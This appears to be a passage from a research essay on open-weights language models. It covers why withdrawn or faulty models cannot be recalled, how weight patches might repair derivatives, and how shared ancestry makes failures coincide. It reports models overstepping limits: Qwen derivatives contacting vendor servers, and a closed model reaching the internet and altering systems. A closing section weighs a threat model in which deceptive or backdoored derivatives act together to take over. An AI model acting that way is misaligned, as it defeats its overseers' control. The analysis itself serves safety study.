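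Developers also found ways to build on LLaMA without distributing it. The developers of Vicuna, an early chat model, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, which users then added to a copy of LLaMA. Removing LLaMA from a website did not stop anyone who already had the leaked weights from using these difference files. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial use. This gave developers a reason to switch and probably reduced LLaMA's use more than the takedown requests had.

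In April 2024, a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and deleted it about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again, and some companies offered it as a hosted service. Microsoft had little legal basis for stopping them because it had released the largest version under Apache 2.0, which gives users a perpetual and irrevocable copyright license.

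Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page in August 2024 without giving a reason. Some software that automatically fetched the weights from that page stopped working, but other users uploaded copies, and developers could fix the problem by changing the address in their code. Eight months earlier, the Stanford Internet Observatory had found child sexual abuse images in a dataset used to train the model. It recommended that distributors stop offering models based on version 1.5 unless they had added safety measures. This amounted to asking for a recall of the base model's derivatives, which Runway's deletion did not remove.

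In all three cases the maker closed one source of downloads and people kept using the model. Nobody knows how many users stopped using it, so we can't tell from these cases how much a withdrawal slows a model's spread. They also differ from the recall of a model with a dangerous fault. Microsoft had skipped a test and had not reported any particular harm, so users had little reason to delete their copies.

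### European law and license terms

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a maker that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning products that contain a model. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market through the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. By analogy, the maker of an open-weights model could comply with a request to withdraw it by deleting its files from public sites. The maker couldn't fully carry out a recall, because it can't disable copies on other people's computers.

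Under the Commission's rules on modified models, a developer who fine-tunes a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original's computation. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the Commission would send its request to the original maker, which doesn't control the derivatives. The Act still lets national authorities order the operator of a finished product that contains the model to correct, withdraw or recall it if it presents a risk, but they have to find each product first.

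Some makers have tried to use their licenses to move users off old versions. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license, which covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". It also reserves the maker's right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically, but the maker has no connection to downloaded weights through which to do either.

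The update clause is also weak for derivatives. The license requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its list of forbidden uses, but lets them choose other terms for their own changes. A developer could therefore publish a fine-tuned model without telling its users to adopt updates to the base model. NTIA also notes that license restrictions can be hard to enforce. The base model's maker would have to find the user, show which version they were running and sue over the failure to update.

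### The US order to remove DeepSeek

In 2026, the US government instead ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove existing ones from their systems immediately. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on July 24, and the public learned of it in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times reports in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

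The order also covers derivatives, at least in part. Agencies must remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by lawyers at the firm Wiley. The Indian Express reports that agencies may not buy such services either, but the purchase ban, as Wiley quotes it, names only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between removal and purchase. The difference may matter little, since an agency that bought a tool built on DeepSeek would have to remove it at once.

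The phrase "DeepSeek implementation" is harder to interpret, and Wiley's alert repeats it without defining it. It seems to cover a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server, as well as one that runs a fine-tuned version. DeepSeek's distilled R1-70B is built on Meta's Llama, but it should count as DeepSeek's own product because DeepSeek made it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers. A very broad reading could include software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code.

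The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own, narrower orders. Only the civilian order includes products built with DeepSeek implementations, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). A contractor could therefore have to remove a DeepSeek derivative from its work for a civilian agency but be allowed to keep it in a military project.

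The government relies mainly on suppliers to check their own products. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied the government with DeepSeek products or products built on them, or used either in their government work. If they find one, they have three business days to report it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the clause also binds all subcontractors, and the underlying law covers software and services in which information technology is only "embedded or incidental". A team at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the removal within the government, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

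Such an inquiry can miss a derivative whose developer never named the base model. For example, Rakuten AI 3.0 very probably descends from DeepSeek V3, but a contractor whose search tool runs on it might see only a Japanese company's name and report nothing, even after an arguably reasonable inquiry. Provenance tests could catch such cases, but they aren't among the reported duties.

Agencies can ask CISA for an exception or more time. ExecutiveGov puts the deadline at 60 days after the order was issued. Counted from July 24, that was September 22, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but an agency that learned in October that a vendor used DeepSeek had already missed the deadline. Until agencies finish removing the products, the department advises them to monitor network traffic, keep more detailed logs and add controls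 against data leaks. These measures also limit the harm from a derivative that nobody has identified.

Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and servers, which store users' data in China. They don't apply to weights that an agency runs on its own computers, where prompts don't have to reach DeepSeek. Other reasons do apply to the weights. MeriTalk reports a warning that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, and IBTimes UK reports another that they may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. The evidence cited for the second warning came from flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software.

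After testing Qwen, Cohere asked governments to clarify whether their limits on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. The removal clause suggests that the limits on DeepSeek do. The order can therefore end a model's use, but only on the systems of organizations that must obey the department. Neither Meta nor Microsoft could end the use of its own withdrawn model. The order also does not repair the model.

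### Adding a correction to a derivative's weights

When a maker publishes corrected base weights, the developer of a derivative can repeat the fine-tuning only if they still have the data and have enough computing power. Someone who only downloaded the derivative usually has neither. Adding the change in the base weights to the derivative's weights may transfer the correction without any training.

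Let F be the change the developer made to a matrix, and let C be the maker's correction:

W_derivative = W_base + F

C = W_fixed − W_base

W_patched = W_derivative + C = W_fixed + F

The patched model has the weights of the corrected base plus the developer's original changes. If the developer published an adapter as a separate file, users can get the same result by loading it on top of the corrected base.

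This arithmetic is exact for the weights but not for behavior. Let L measure how strongly the fault shows, and let G be its gradient at the derivative's weights. For a small correction,

L(patched) ≈ L(derivative) + C · G

The correction C helps a fine-tuned model if C · G is negative, where G is the gradient in that model. The maker chose C by studying the base model, where the gradient may have been different. If fine-tuning has changed the gradient only a little, the correction should still work. If fine-tuning has rearranged the part of the network responsible for the fault, C · G may be close to zero, in which case the correction does little or nothing, or positive, in which case it makes the fault worse.

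Under-trained tokens should be the easiest flaw to repair in a derivative. Fine-tuning leaves most of their input rows at the base's values, so adding the correction C to those rows gives exactly the corrected values. Fine-tuning does change the later layers, but they still handle ordinary tokens, so they should also handle corrected rows, which resemble ordinary ones. Fine-tuning has more chances to interfere with the correction when the flaw is a disposition spread across many layers.

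A patch can also fail for practical reasons:

- Its matrices have to match the derivative's in size and order. A student that started from other weights can't use it, and a new vocabulary rules out corrections to the token rows.
- The developer may already have trained the fault out, in which case the patch pushes the model too far the other way.
- Merging dilutes it. If someone averages a patched model with an unpatched one from the same base, the result contains only half of C.
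- Quantization can erase or exaggerate it. In the four-bit format described earlier, with a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. If a correction first raises the weight to 0.0244, it still becomes 0.02. If the correction raises it to 0.0254, it becomes 0.03, a change five times as large as the maker intended. Keeping the correction in a separate adapter at higher precision avoids this.

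### A test on Llama and Qwen derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested whether a patch computed once on a base model can work on many of its public derivatives. The patch is meant to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened, not to repair a fault in the base.

They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the instruction-trained base and recorded its internal activity at the end of each prompt. In each layer, they subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, along which the model's activity differs when a request is harmful. The correction to a matrix W is

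ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

where λ sets the strength. In the base, this multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, a value of 5 along v becomes 6. Computing the directions for a small model took one or two minutes on a single chip.

Han and Takahashi saved the correction as an adapter and added it to the derivatives without recalculating it. As a simplified example, suppose the base gives a value of 5 along v for some harmful request, and fine-tuning has reduced it to 1. The patch adds 0.2 × 5 = 1, which doubles the derivative's value to 2 but restores only part of what fine-tuning removed.

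They used 15 public benchmarks to test eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and four fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B. One of the Llama models was the original pretrained version, before Meta's instruction training. The average scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better in every column. The "Harmless requests" column shows how often a model answers such requests instead of refusing.

| Models | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Average |
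|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, instruction-trained | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Eight Llama models | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| The same, patched | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen base | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Four Qwen derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, patched | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

In the Llama family, the patch recovered about 55% of the average loss. Safety rose above the base model's score, but general ability, which had fallen the most, did not recover. The Qwen derivatives had mostly lost the ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, and the patch made them refuse harmless requests slightly more often. The patch's average gain in the Qwen models came almost entirely from scores that had fallen little or not at all.

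Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. One Llama derivative gained 6.5 points overall and one Qwen derivative gained 0.1, while three Llama derivatives lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points. Two of those three, Vikhr-Instruct and CyberXP, had scored higher than the base before the patch, so they had little to repair. Han and Takahashi could not predict the gain from how far fine-tuning had moved a model from its base, so a developer would have to patch a model and test it to find out.

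The correction's effect depended on the choice of harmless prompts. When Han and Takahashi replaced theirs with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and recomputed the correction, Vikhr-Instruct's overall change went from −1.8 to +0.5 points. The original prompts included the kinds of question used to test for excessive refusal, so subtracting their average probably pushed the model away from answering such questions.

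Results were weaker on larger models. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.6 points on average. Four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B gained 5.6 points on safety but lost 7.6 on harmless requests, and their overall average fell by 0.4. Companies are more likely to build products on models this large than on models with one billion weights.

Two existing methods did no better overall than the new patch on the Llama models. RESTA makes an unsafe copy of the base model, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds half the difference to each derivative. It matched the patch's average gain of 2.3 points, with a smaller gain in safety and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. SafetyLock changes the model's internal activity while it runs. It raised safety by 5.8 points but made the models refuse far more harmless requests, and their average fell by 2.4 points.

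The measurements are uncertain. Three AI models judged each response, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. On some groups of models, relying on a single judge would have shown a safety loss instead of a gain. The test prompts also came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to compute the direction, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar requests. Han and Takahashi warn that someone could reverse the sign of the correction to weaken a model's refusals, so they plan to release the adapters in stages.

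If a fault comes from the base model, the maker would also need to produce the correction. Han and Takahashi could take theirs from a base that already behaved better than most of its derivatives. A biased base has no better behavior to copy, so its maker would have to retrain it, as Nous Research did with Qwen, and use the difference in weights as the correction. It is still unknown whether such a correction would work on the many other Qwen derivatives.

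### Who would install a patch

A patch helps only if the holder of a derivative knows which base it came from, hears about the fault, and decides the repair is worth the trouble. The holder also has to test the result, because the patch in Han and Takahashi's study made a quarter of the small derivatives worse. Their evaluation used 12,538 prompts. A company might do this for its main product, but a student who uploaded a model two years ago almost certainly won't.

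Researchers do not seem to have measured how often developers update a derivative after its base changes. This rate is the most important missing figure for comparing open and closed release, because it determines the share of users who stay on the faulty version. Old models remain popular, which suggests that the share is large for small components, but software may keep using an old model simply because it works.

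A patch could have one important advantage over a corrected base. If every developer waits for the model they started from to improve, a correction has to pass through each generation in turn. Suppose half of all developers update when their parent model does. The chance that a correction reaches a model four steps from the original is then

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

If a patch works on any descendant, the holder of that model can apply it without waiting for anyone else, so the model has a 50% chance of being fixed. The difference between a patch and a corrected base would be large in a family like Granite 3.1's, where 128 of the 146 derivatives descend from two fine-tunes. If each fine-tune's developer also has a 50% chance of updating, there is a one in four chance that neither does, and a corrected base would then reach none of the 128. However, Han and Takahashi's results don't show whether a patch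 still works after several generations of training.

Unless its developer has specified a version, software that loads a model by name from Hugging Face normally gets the newest files on the maker's page automatically, so the maker could replace faulty weights in many products at once. But an attacker who took over the maker's account could spread a backdoor the same way, so careful developers specify a fixed version, which also blocks repairs.

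Buyers can also require suppliers to pass on warnings. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, has a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause covers purchases in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. Suppliers have to report security incidents and changes to the model, and they remain responsible even if another company made the model. This gives a supplier a reason to follow news about its base model. But a supplier that downloaded the weights has no contract with the maker and may have to rely on public announcements.

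### Testing and staging before release

Because repairs don't reliably reach most copies of a released model, many researchers focus on finding faults before publication. In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through a hosted service or to selected researchers and publishes the weights later, if at all. While the developer still runs every copy, it can fix a fault for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

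How much this helps depends on how long the stage lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that users have a 10% chance of finding a particular fault in each month of hosted access. They then have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of finding it before release if the stage lasts six months, and a 72% chance if it lasts a year. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Competitors may overtake a developer that waits a year, so commercial pressure favors short stages.

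Hosted access is well suited to finding rare behaviors. A 95% chance of seeing one as rare as Qwen's attempted connections requires 300,000 agent actions, which a service that handles 10 million a week completes in about five hours. This works only if someone is watching the network traffic and the model is doing the same kind of work as it will after release.

Other faults are easier to find with access to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and careful selection of training data the two most important measures. Auditors with full access can fine-tune the model before release to see which behaviors change, something they can't learn from its answers alone. A maker could use such an audit to check whether a known bias survives in typical derivatives.

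Developers can't count on filtering a base model's training data to keep biases and other unwanted tendencies out of the models fine-tuned from it, though filtering is more promising for dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that removing text about a whole scientific field can leave a model lastingly ignorant of it, but that filtering doesn't have the same lasting effect on simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusals.

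Governments have so far done little to require such tests for open models. According to MacCarthy, the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weights models. He thinks the reviews should cover models whether or not their weights are released, and cites Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. An earlier closed version reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems.

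Chinese developers became more cautious about releases during 2026, after their government proposed a ban on exporting AI that could attack critical infrastructure. According to Ding and Anderson's November report for Bloomberg, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI reviewed the model's security and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems. These precautions address misuse and could leave a model's biases and tokenizer faults in place.

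Alibaba went further and launched the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. If the company finds a fault in that model, it can correct every copy on its own servers, but outsiders have fewer ways to discover or repair the fault. The decision does not affect the more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face had counted by the end of November. It may also prolong the use of older versions, because developers who want to fine-tune a Qwen model will have to choose one whose weights are available, such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which tried to upload a test string to Beijing in Cohere's test.

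## Whether shared ancestry makes failures coincide

If nobody can repair every copy of a faulty model, the harm also depends on whether the copies fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 products each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about 10 are down on a typical day, and customers can turn to the other 990. If they always fail together, all 1,000 are down on one day in 100 and work on the rest. Both cases average 10 failures a day, but a backup service that can handle 10 failures at once may not be able to handle 1,000.

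Shared failures also make a second model less useful as a check. If two models each miss 1% of malicious files and their mistakes are independent, a company that uses both misses one malicious file in 10,000. If both models miss the same files, the company still misses one in 100.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable disaster.

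In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or a program available to both. The program is more accurate than a recruiter, but firms that both use it get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. They proved that, under two conditions on the ranking errors, there is always some more accurate program that each firm would rationally choose, even though both firms would do better if both used recruiters.

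In an invented example, one of three candidates is good and the other two would add almost nothing. The errors follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5, a recruiter puts the good candidate first 57.1% of the time. With a factor of 0.46, the program does so 59.8% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

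| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses the program | 46.0% | 43.7% |

A firm improves its own chance by using the program, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 43.7% chance, compared with 44.2% when both use recruiters. With a shared program, the firm that hires second gets the next candidate in the same ranking, rather than a fresh judgment of the remaining candidates from its own recruiter.

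The loss in this example is only about 1%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible arrangement produces at most twice the total value that firms get when each chooses in its own interest. The proof assumes that every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a source systematically violates this assumption, the guarantee weakens, and in the extreme case the loss has no limit. A bias that many hiring tools inherit from one base model could cause such a violation.

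These results count the cost to the firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked instead at the people whom the firms judge, and especially at someone whom every system fails. Their measure is

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

Suppose three employers' programs each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If the mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly reject the same 0.8% of applicants. If all three actually wrongly reject the same 4%, then H, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected from independent mistakes, is 5.

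Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people more often. They trained separate models on credit and census records to make different predictions, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In most tests, H, which measures how much the models' failures coincide, was higher when the models learned from the same people's records than when each learned from different people's. Error rates were almost the same in both cases, so accuracy scores would not have revealed the difference.

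Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results when they tested whether sharing a base model makes models fail on the same people. In one test, they built models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained only on those photographs failed on the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a base model for images. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the photo collection.

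They also adapted the language model RoBERTa to four text-classification tasks. Training only a new output layer led to more shared failure than fine-tuning the whole model, but a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged led to about as much as full fine-tuning. The share of weights that two derivatives have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together. The four tasks used unrelated texts, so this comparison covers failures for groups, not individuals.

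### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Pairs of models agreed on 42.3% of the questions that both got wrong, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 12.7%. For 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

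Kim and colleagues estimated how this agreement varied with the models' features. On the Hugging Face questions, it was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. For unrelated models of average accuracy, the estimated agreement was about 40%, still three times the chance rate. Architecture is also only a rough sign of ancestry.

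On the Stanford questions, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. Agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when they came from the same company. A few pairs, though, made almost identical errors. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which reads images, and its closely related text-only Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

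These percentages concern only the questions that both models got wrong. They don't show how many such questions there were. Two models that are each right 80% of the time could both be wrong on 20% of questions or on none. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes account of both. It compares the models' overall agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

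κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each 70% accurate on four-choice questions would agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of them. If the models actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Leaving out pairs from the same developer removes many cases of shared ancestry, so shared weights probably don't explain the trend. Harder questions explained little of it either, and the trend was stronger among instruction-trained models. Earlier, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) used patterns in models' wrong answers to sort the models into a family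 tree.

Models that make similar mistakes are also poor judges of each other. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, the graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. A company that uses one derivative to check another from the same base may therefore miss faults that the two share.

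Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants by having 20 models score 60 resumes for 30 jobs. Each simulated firm interviewed the top-scoring quarter. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% received none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would reject the same 75%.

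Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs. In a simulation where each firm had one vacancy, the applicants who did find work got jobs they liked better when all firms ranked them with the same model, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from.

### Predicting a model's scores from its lineage

A more direct test of ancestry is whether a model's relatives help predict its results. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) collected the declared parents of 2,934 models on Hugging Face and the models' answers to about 21,000 test questions. Their prediction method summarizes each model's strengths as a list of numbers and pushes the lists of parents and children to be more similar.

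On 200 models held out of training, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.579 with the actual scores. A method that used each model's architecture, size and type instead of its parents reached 0.256. Simply averaging the results of a model's closest relatives reached 0.523, so most of the improvement came from lineage.

Among 143 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.719, 0.460 and 0.367. These figures come from only 18 test models, so the 0.719 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Averaging relatives' results worked fairly well for difficult reasoning problems (0.612) and poorly for following instructions (0.175). Fine-tuning and merging seem to change instruction following more than reasoning ability, which fits the earlier evidence that some dispositions shift easily.

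Tamura and colleagues predicted models' scores, not whether the models fail together. Two derivatives that both score 70% may get different questions wrong. A score on a public test is also weak evidence about rare behavior such as a backdoor.

### Shared ancestry and shared training data

Models that share no weights can still make the same mistakes, for several reasons. If many web pages repeat a misconception, models that learned from those pages may all repeat it. Two developers may have trained their models on answers from the same teacher model. The test can also exaggerate the similarity, because one wrong answer may be more plausible than the rest. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will give the same correct answer and the test will mark it as a mistake.

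Researchers could separate the effect of weights from that of data by training two base models on the same text from different random starting weights, then fine-tuning each in several ways. If derivatives of one base shared more mistakes with each other than with derivatives of the other, the difference would come from ancestry, not the text. None of the studies above does this, so they show that errors coincide widely but not how much of that overlap would disappear if every product had its own separately trained base.

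Whether shared ancestry makes failures coincide probably depends on the flaw. A buyer who wants a model that doesn't repeat a common misconception gains little by switching to another base trained on the same web pages. But switching would avoid a habit peculiar to one base, such as Qwen3.8's requests to Alibaba's server. Under-trained tokens can be peculiar to one base or common to several, since makers also share vocabulary files.

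### A model of inherited flaws

For a flaw that comes only from the base, a short calculation shows how strongly ancestry links the derivatives. Let q be the probability that the base has the flaw, and let s be the retention probability. Assume that, once the flaw exists, each derivative keeps or loses it independently. One derivative then has the flaw with probability qs, and two derivatives both have it with probability qs². Their covariance is

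qs² − (qs)² = qs²(1 − q)

Dividing this by the variance for one derivative, qs(1 − qs), gives the correlation between the two:

ρ = s(1 − q) / (1 − qs)

When q is small, the correlation is close to s. The evidence on whether flaws survive fine-tuning is therefore also evidence on how far they coincide. For q = 0.01 and 1,000 derivatives, the results are:

| Retention probability s | Correlation | Average number affected | Number affected if the base has the flaw |
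|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 9 | 900 |

The average doesn't show how likely it is that many models have the flaw at once. If 1,000 unrelated models each had a 0.2% chance of a flaw, the average would also be 2, but the chance of finding 10 or more affected models would be about one in 20,000. With a shared base and s = 0.2, there is a 1% chance that about 200 have the flaw. So a flaw can affect many products even if four-fifths of derivatives lose it.

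Derivatives in real families may be more closely linked than in this calculation. Suppose all 1,000 descend from a single fine-tune of the base, that this fine-tune has a 20% chance of keeping the flaw if the base has it, and that no later training removes it. The average number of derivatives with the flaw is still 2, but there is now a 0.2% chance that all 1,000 have it and a 99.8% chance that none do.

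A backdoor's attack success rate measures how often one derivative acts on the trigger, while s depends on how many derivatives have the backdoor. If a backdoor works 20% of the time in every derivative, s is 1. If the responses are independent, about 200 of the 1,000 derivatives would act on the first exposure to the trigger, and about 890 would act at least once in ten exposures. But the responses may not be independent, because the derivatives may be vulnerable to the same wording. In that case, one prompt could set off the backdoor in nearly all of them and another in none.

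A shared flaw causes a joint failure only if something also triggers it in many models at once. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, tried Alibaba's proxy in 14.5% of Forum AI's runs with a blocked page. If a popular website began to refuse automated visitors, and 1,000 agents that had kept this behavior were all refused on the same morning, about 145 of them might contact the same server, even without communicating or sharing a plan.

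### The argument that a misaligned base could cause a catastrophe

Hubinger (2020) raises a more serious version of this concern in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to be very similar during "takeoff", the period in which AI systems become much more capable than today's. Training a system would cost far more than running it, so most organizations would buy, copy or fine-tune an existing one. Competitors would also repeat methods that had already worked. As a result, either nearly all the systems would be aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend, or nearly all would be misaligned.

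Hubinger's argument is about advanced AI in general, not open weights in particular. For an open base model to cause a catastrophe through its derivatives, four things would have to be true:

- The base is misaligned, and its maker doesn't notice before release.
- The misaligned disposition survives the training that produces the derivatives.
- Enough derivatives have real access, for example to servers, money or other people's software.
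- They act at about the same time, because they meet a common trigger or because they reason alike.

Little evidence supports the assumption that the base model is misaligned and nobody has noticed. Experiments show that a model can hide a harmful behavior that researchers trained into it, but nobody has shown that a released base model pursues a hidden goal of its own. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that a model may be deceptive without being good at hiding it. Hubinger agreed that developers would presumably catch such a model in training and not deploy it, but he is concerned about a model capable enough to pass developers' tests. A planted backdoor could also take the place of a misaligned goal, without the model needing a plan of its own.

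A main disagreement in the same discussion was whether the disposition would survive fine-tuning. The commenter thought that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, which differs from one use to another. Hubinger replied that, once a model is general enough, fine-tuning only points it to a task it can already do and doesn't change its underlying aims. Today's evidence doesn't settle this, because biases, refusals and backdoors survive fine-tuning to very different degrees. No experiment has followed a long-term goal from a base model into derivatives made by independent developers. Hubinger's reply fits products like Composer 2 less well, because the heavy RL behind them does more than point a model to a task.

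Real access is the easiest condition to meet, since companies already let coding agents run commands and customer-service agents handle accounts. Only a few thousand public derivatives seem to have substantial use, but a catastrophe would require enough derivatives, not all of them, to have access to important systems. Nobody has counted how many derivatives of any base model have that access.

The simplest way for derivatives to act together is through a common trigger, such as a date, a news event or a phrase on a page that many agents read. The models would not need information about one another, and a person who planted a backdoor could choose when they act. More generally, a weakness found in a public base model may also be exploitable in its derivatives.

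Coordination by common reasoning requires much more of the models. Each would have to conclude that other derivatives share its goal, that they will act on the same evidence, and that it is time to act. Hubinger thinks that systems with nearly the same weights could do this easily. The commenter answered that people are built alike too and still often fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can conflict if each pursues its own benefit or its user's, as when two copies of one model negotiate for rival companies. Derivatives also see different instructions and documents, so they may reach different conclusions about when to act.

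Hubinger expects deceptive systems to wait until they can succeed together, which would make an early, failed attempt less likely to serve as a warning. Another participant in the discussion argued that if models learn to deceive and to judge their own chances before they are able to take over, they won't try until they are likely to succeed. The objection was that a model might deceive people for much smaller gains, such as getting a company's chief executive to hand over money, and that this would be a warning. Such a case seems likely if derivatives have many different tasks, since some would have reason to act early.

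### Objections and replies

Even if all derivatives inherited the same disposition, they probably couldn't all act on it at once, because their tasks and permissions differ. A model that ranks restaurants can't delete a company's files. But derivatives that do the same job often have similar permissions. Coding agents, for example, need to read files and run commands. Derivatives with the same kind of access may therefore be similar enough to fail together, even if the whole family is not.

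Another objection is that open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, so defenders would have better systems than the derivatives. This is a strong reason to doubt a takeover that requires a model to outwit its opponents. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a backdoor that deletes files, since a weak model can do that with the right permissions. Closed models can also share flaws. If 1,000 companies use one closed model, every copy has the same flaws (s = 1). Separate fine-tuning of an open model may reduce the correlation, but the provider of a closed model can shut down all the copies at once.

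Competition between base models reduces the number of derivatives that one flaw can reach. Suppose 1,000 derivatives are divided equally among five bases, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw, and a flaw passes to 90% of a base's derivatives (s = 0.9). A flaw in one base then affects 180 derivatives, compared with 900 if all 1,000 shared a single base. The chance that at least one base is flawed rises from 1% to 4.9%, but the average number of derivatives affected is 9 in both cases.

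In practice, developers don't spread themselves evenly. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, examined fine-tunes of models that process both images and text on Hugging Face. Three base models accounted for 48.9% of the recorded links between such a model and its parent, and one accounted for 28.2%. A few early models dominated at first, and developers' choices later became more varied. One way to summarize the shares is

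effective number of bases = 1 / Σ (share of each base)²

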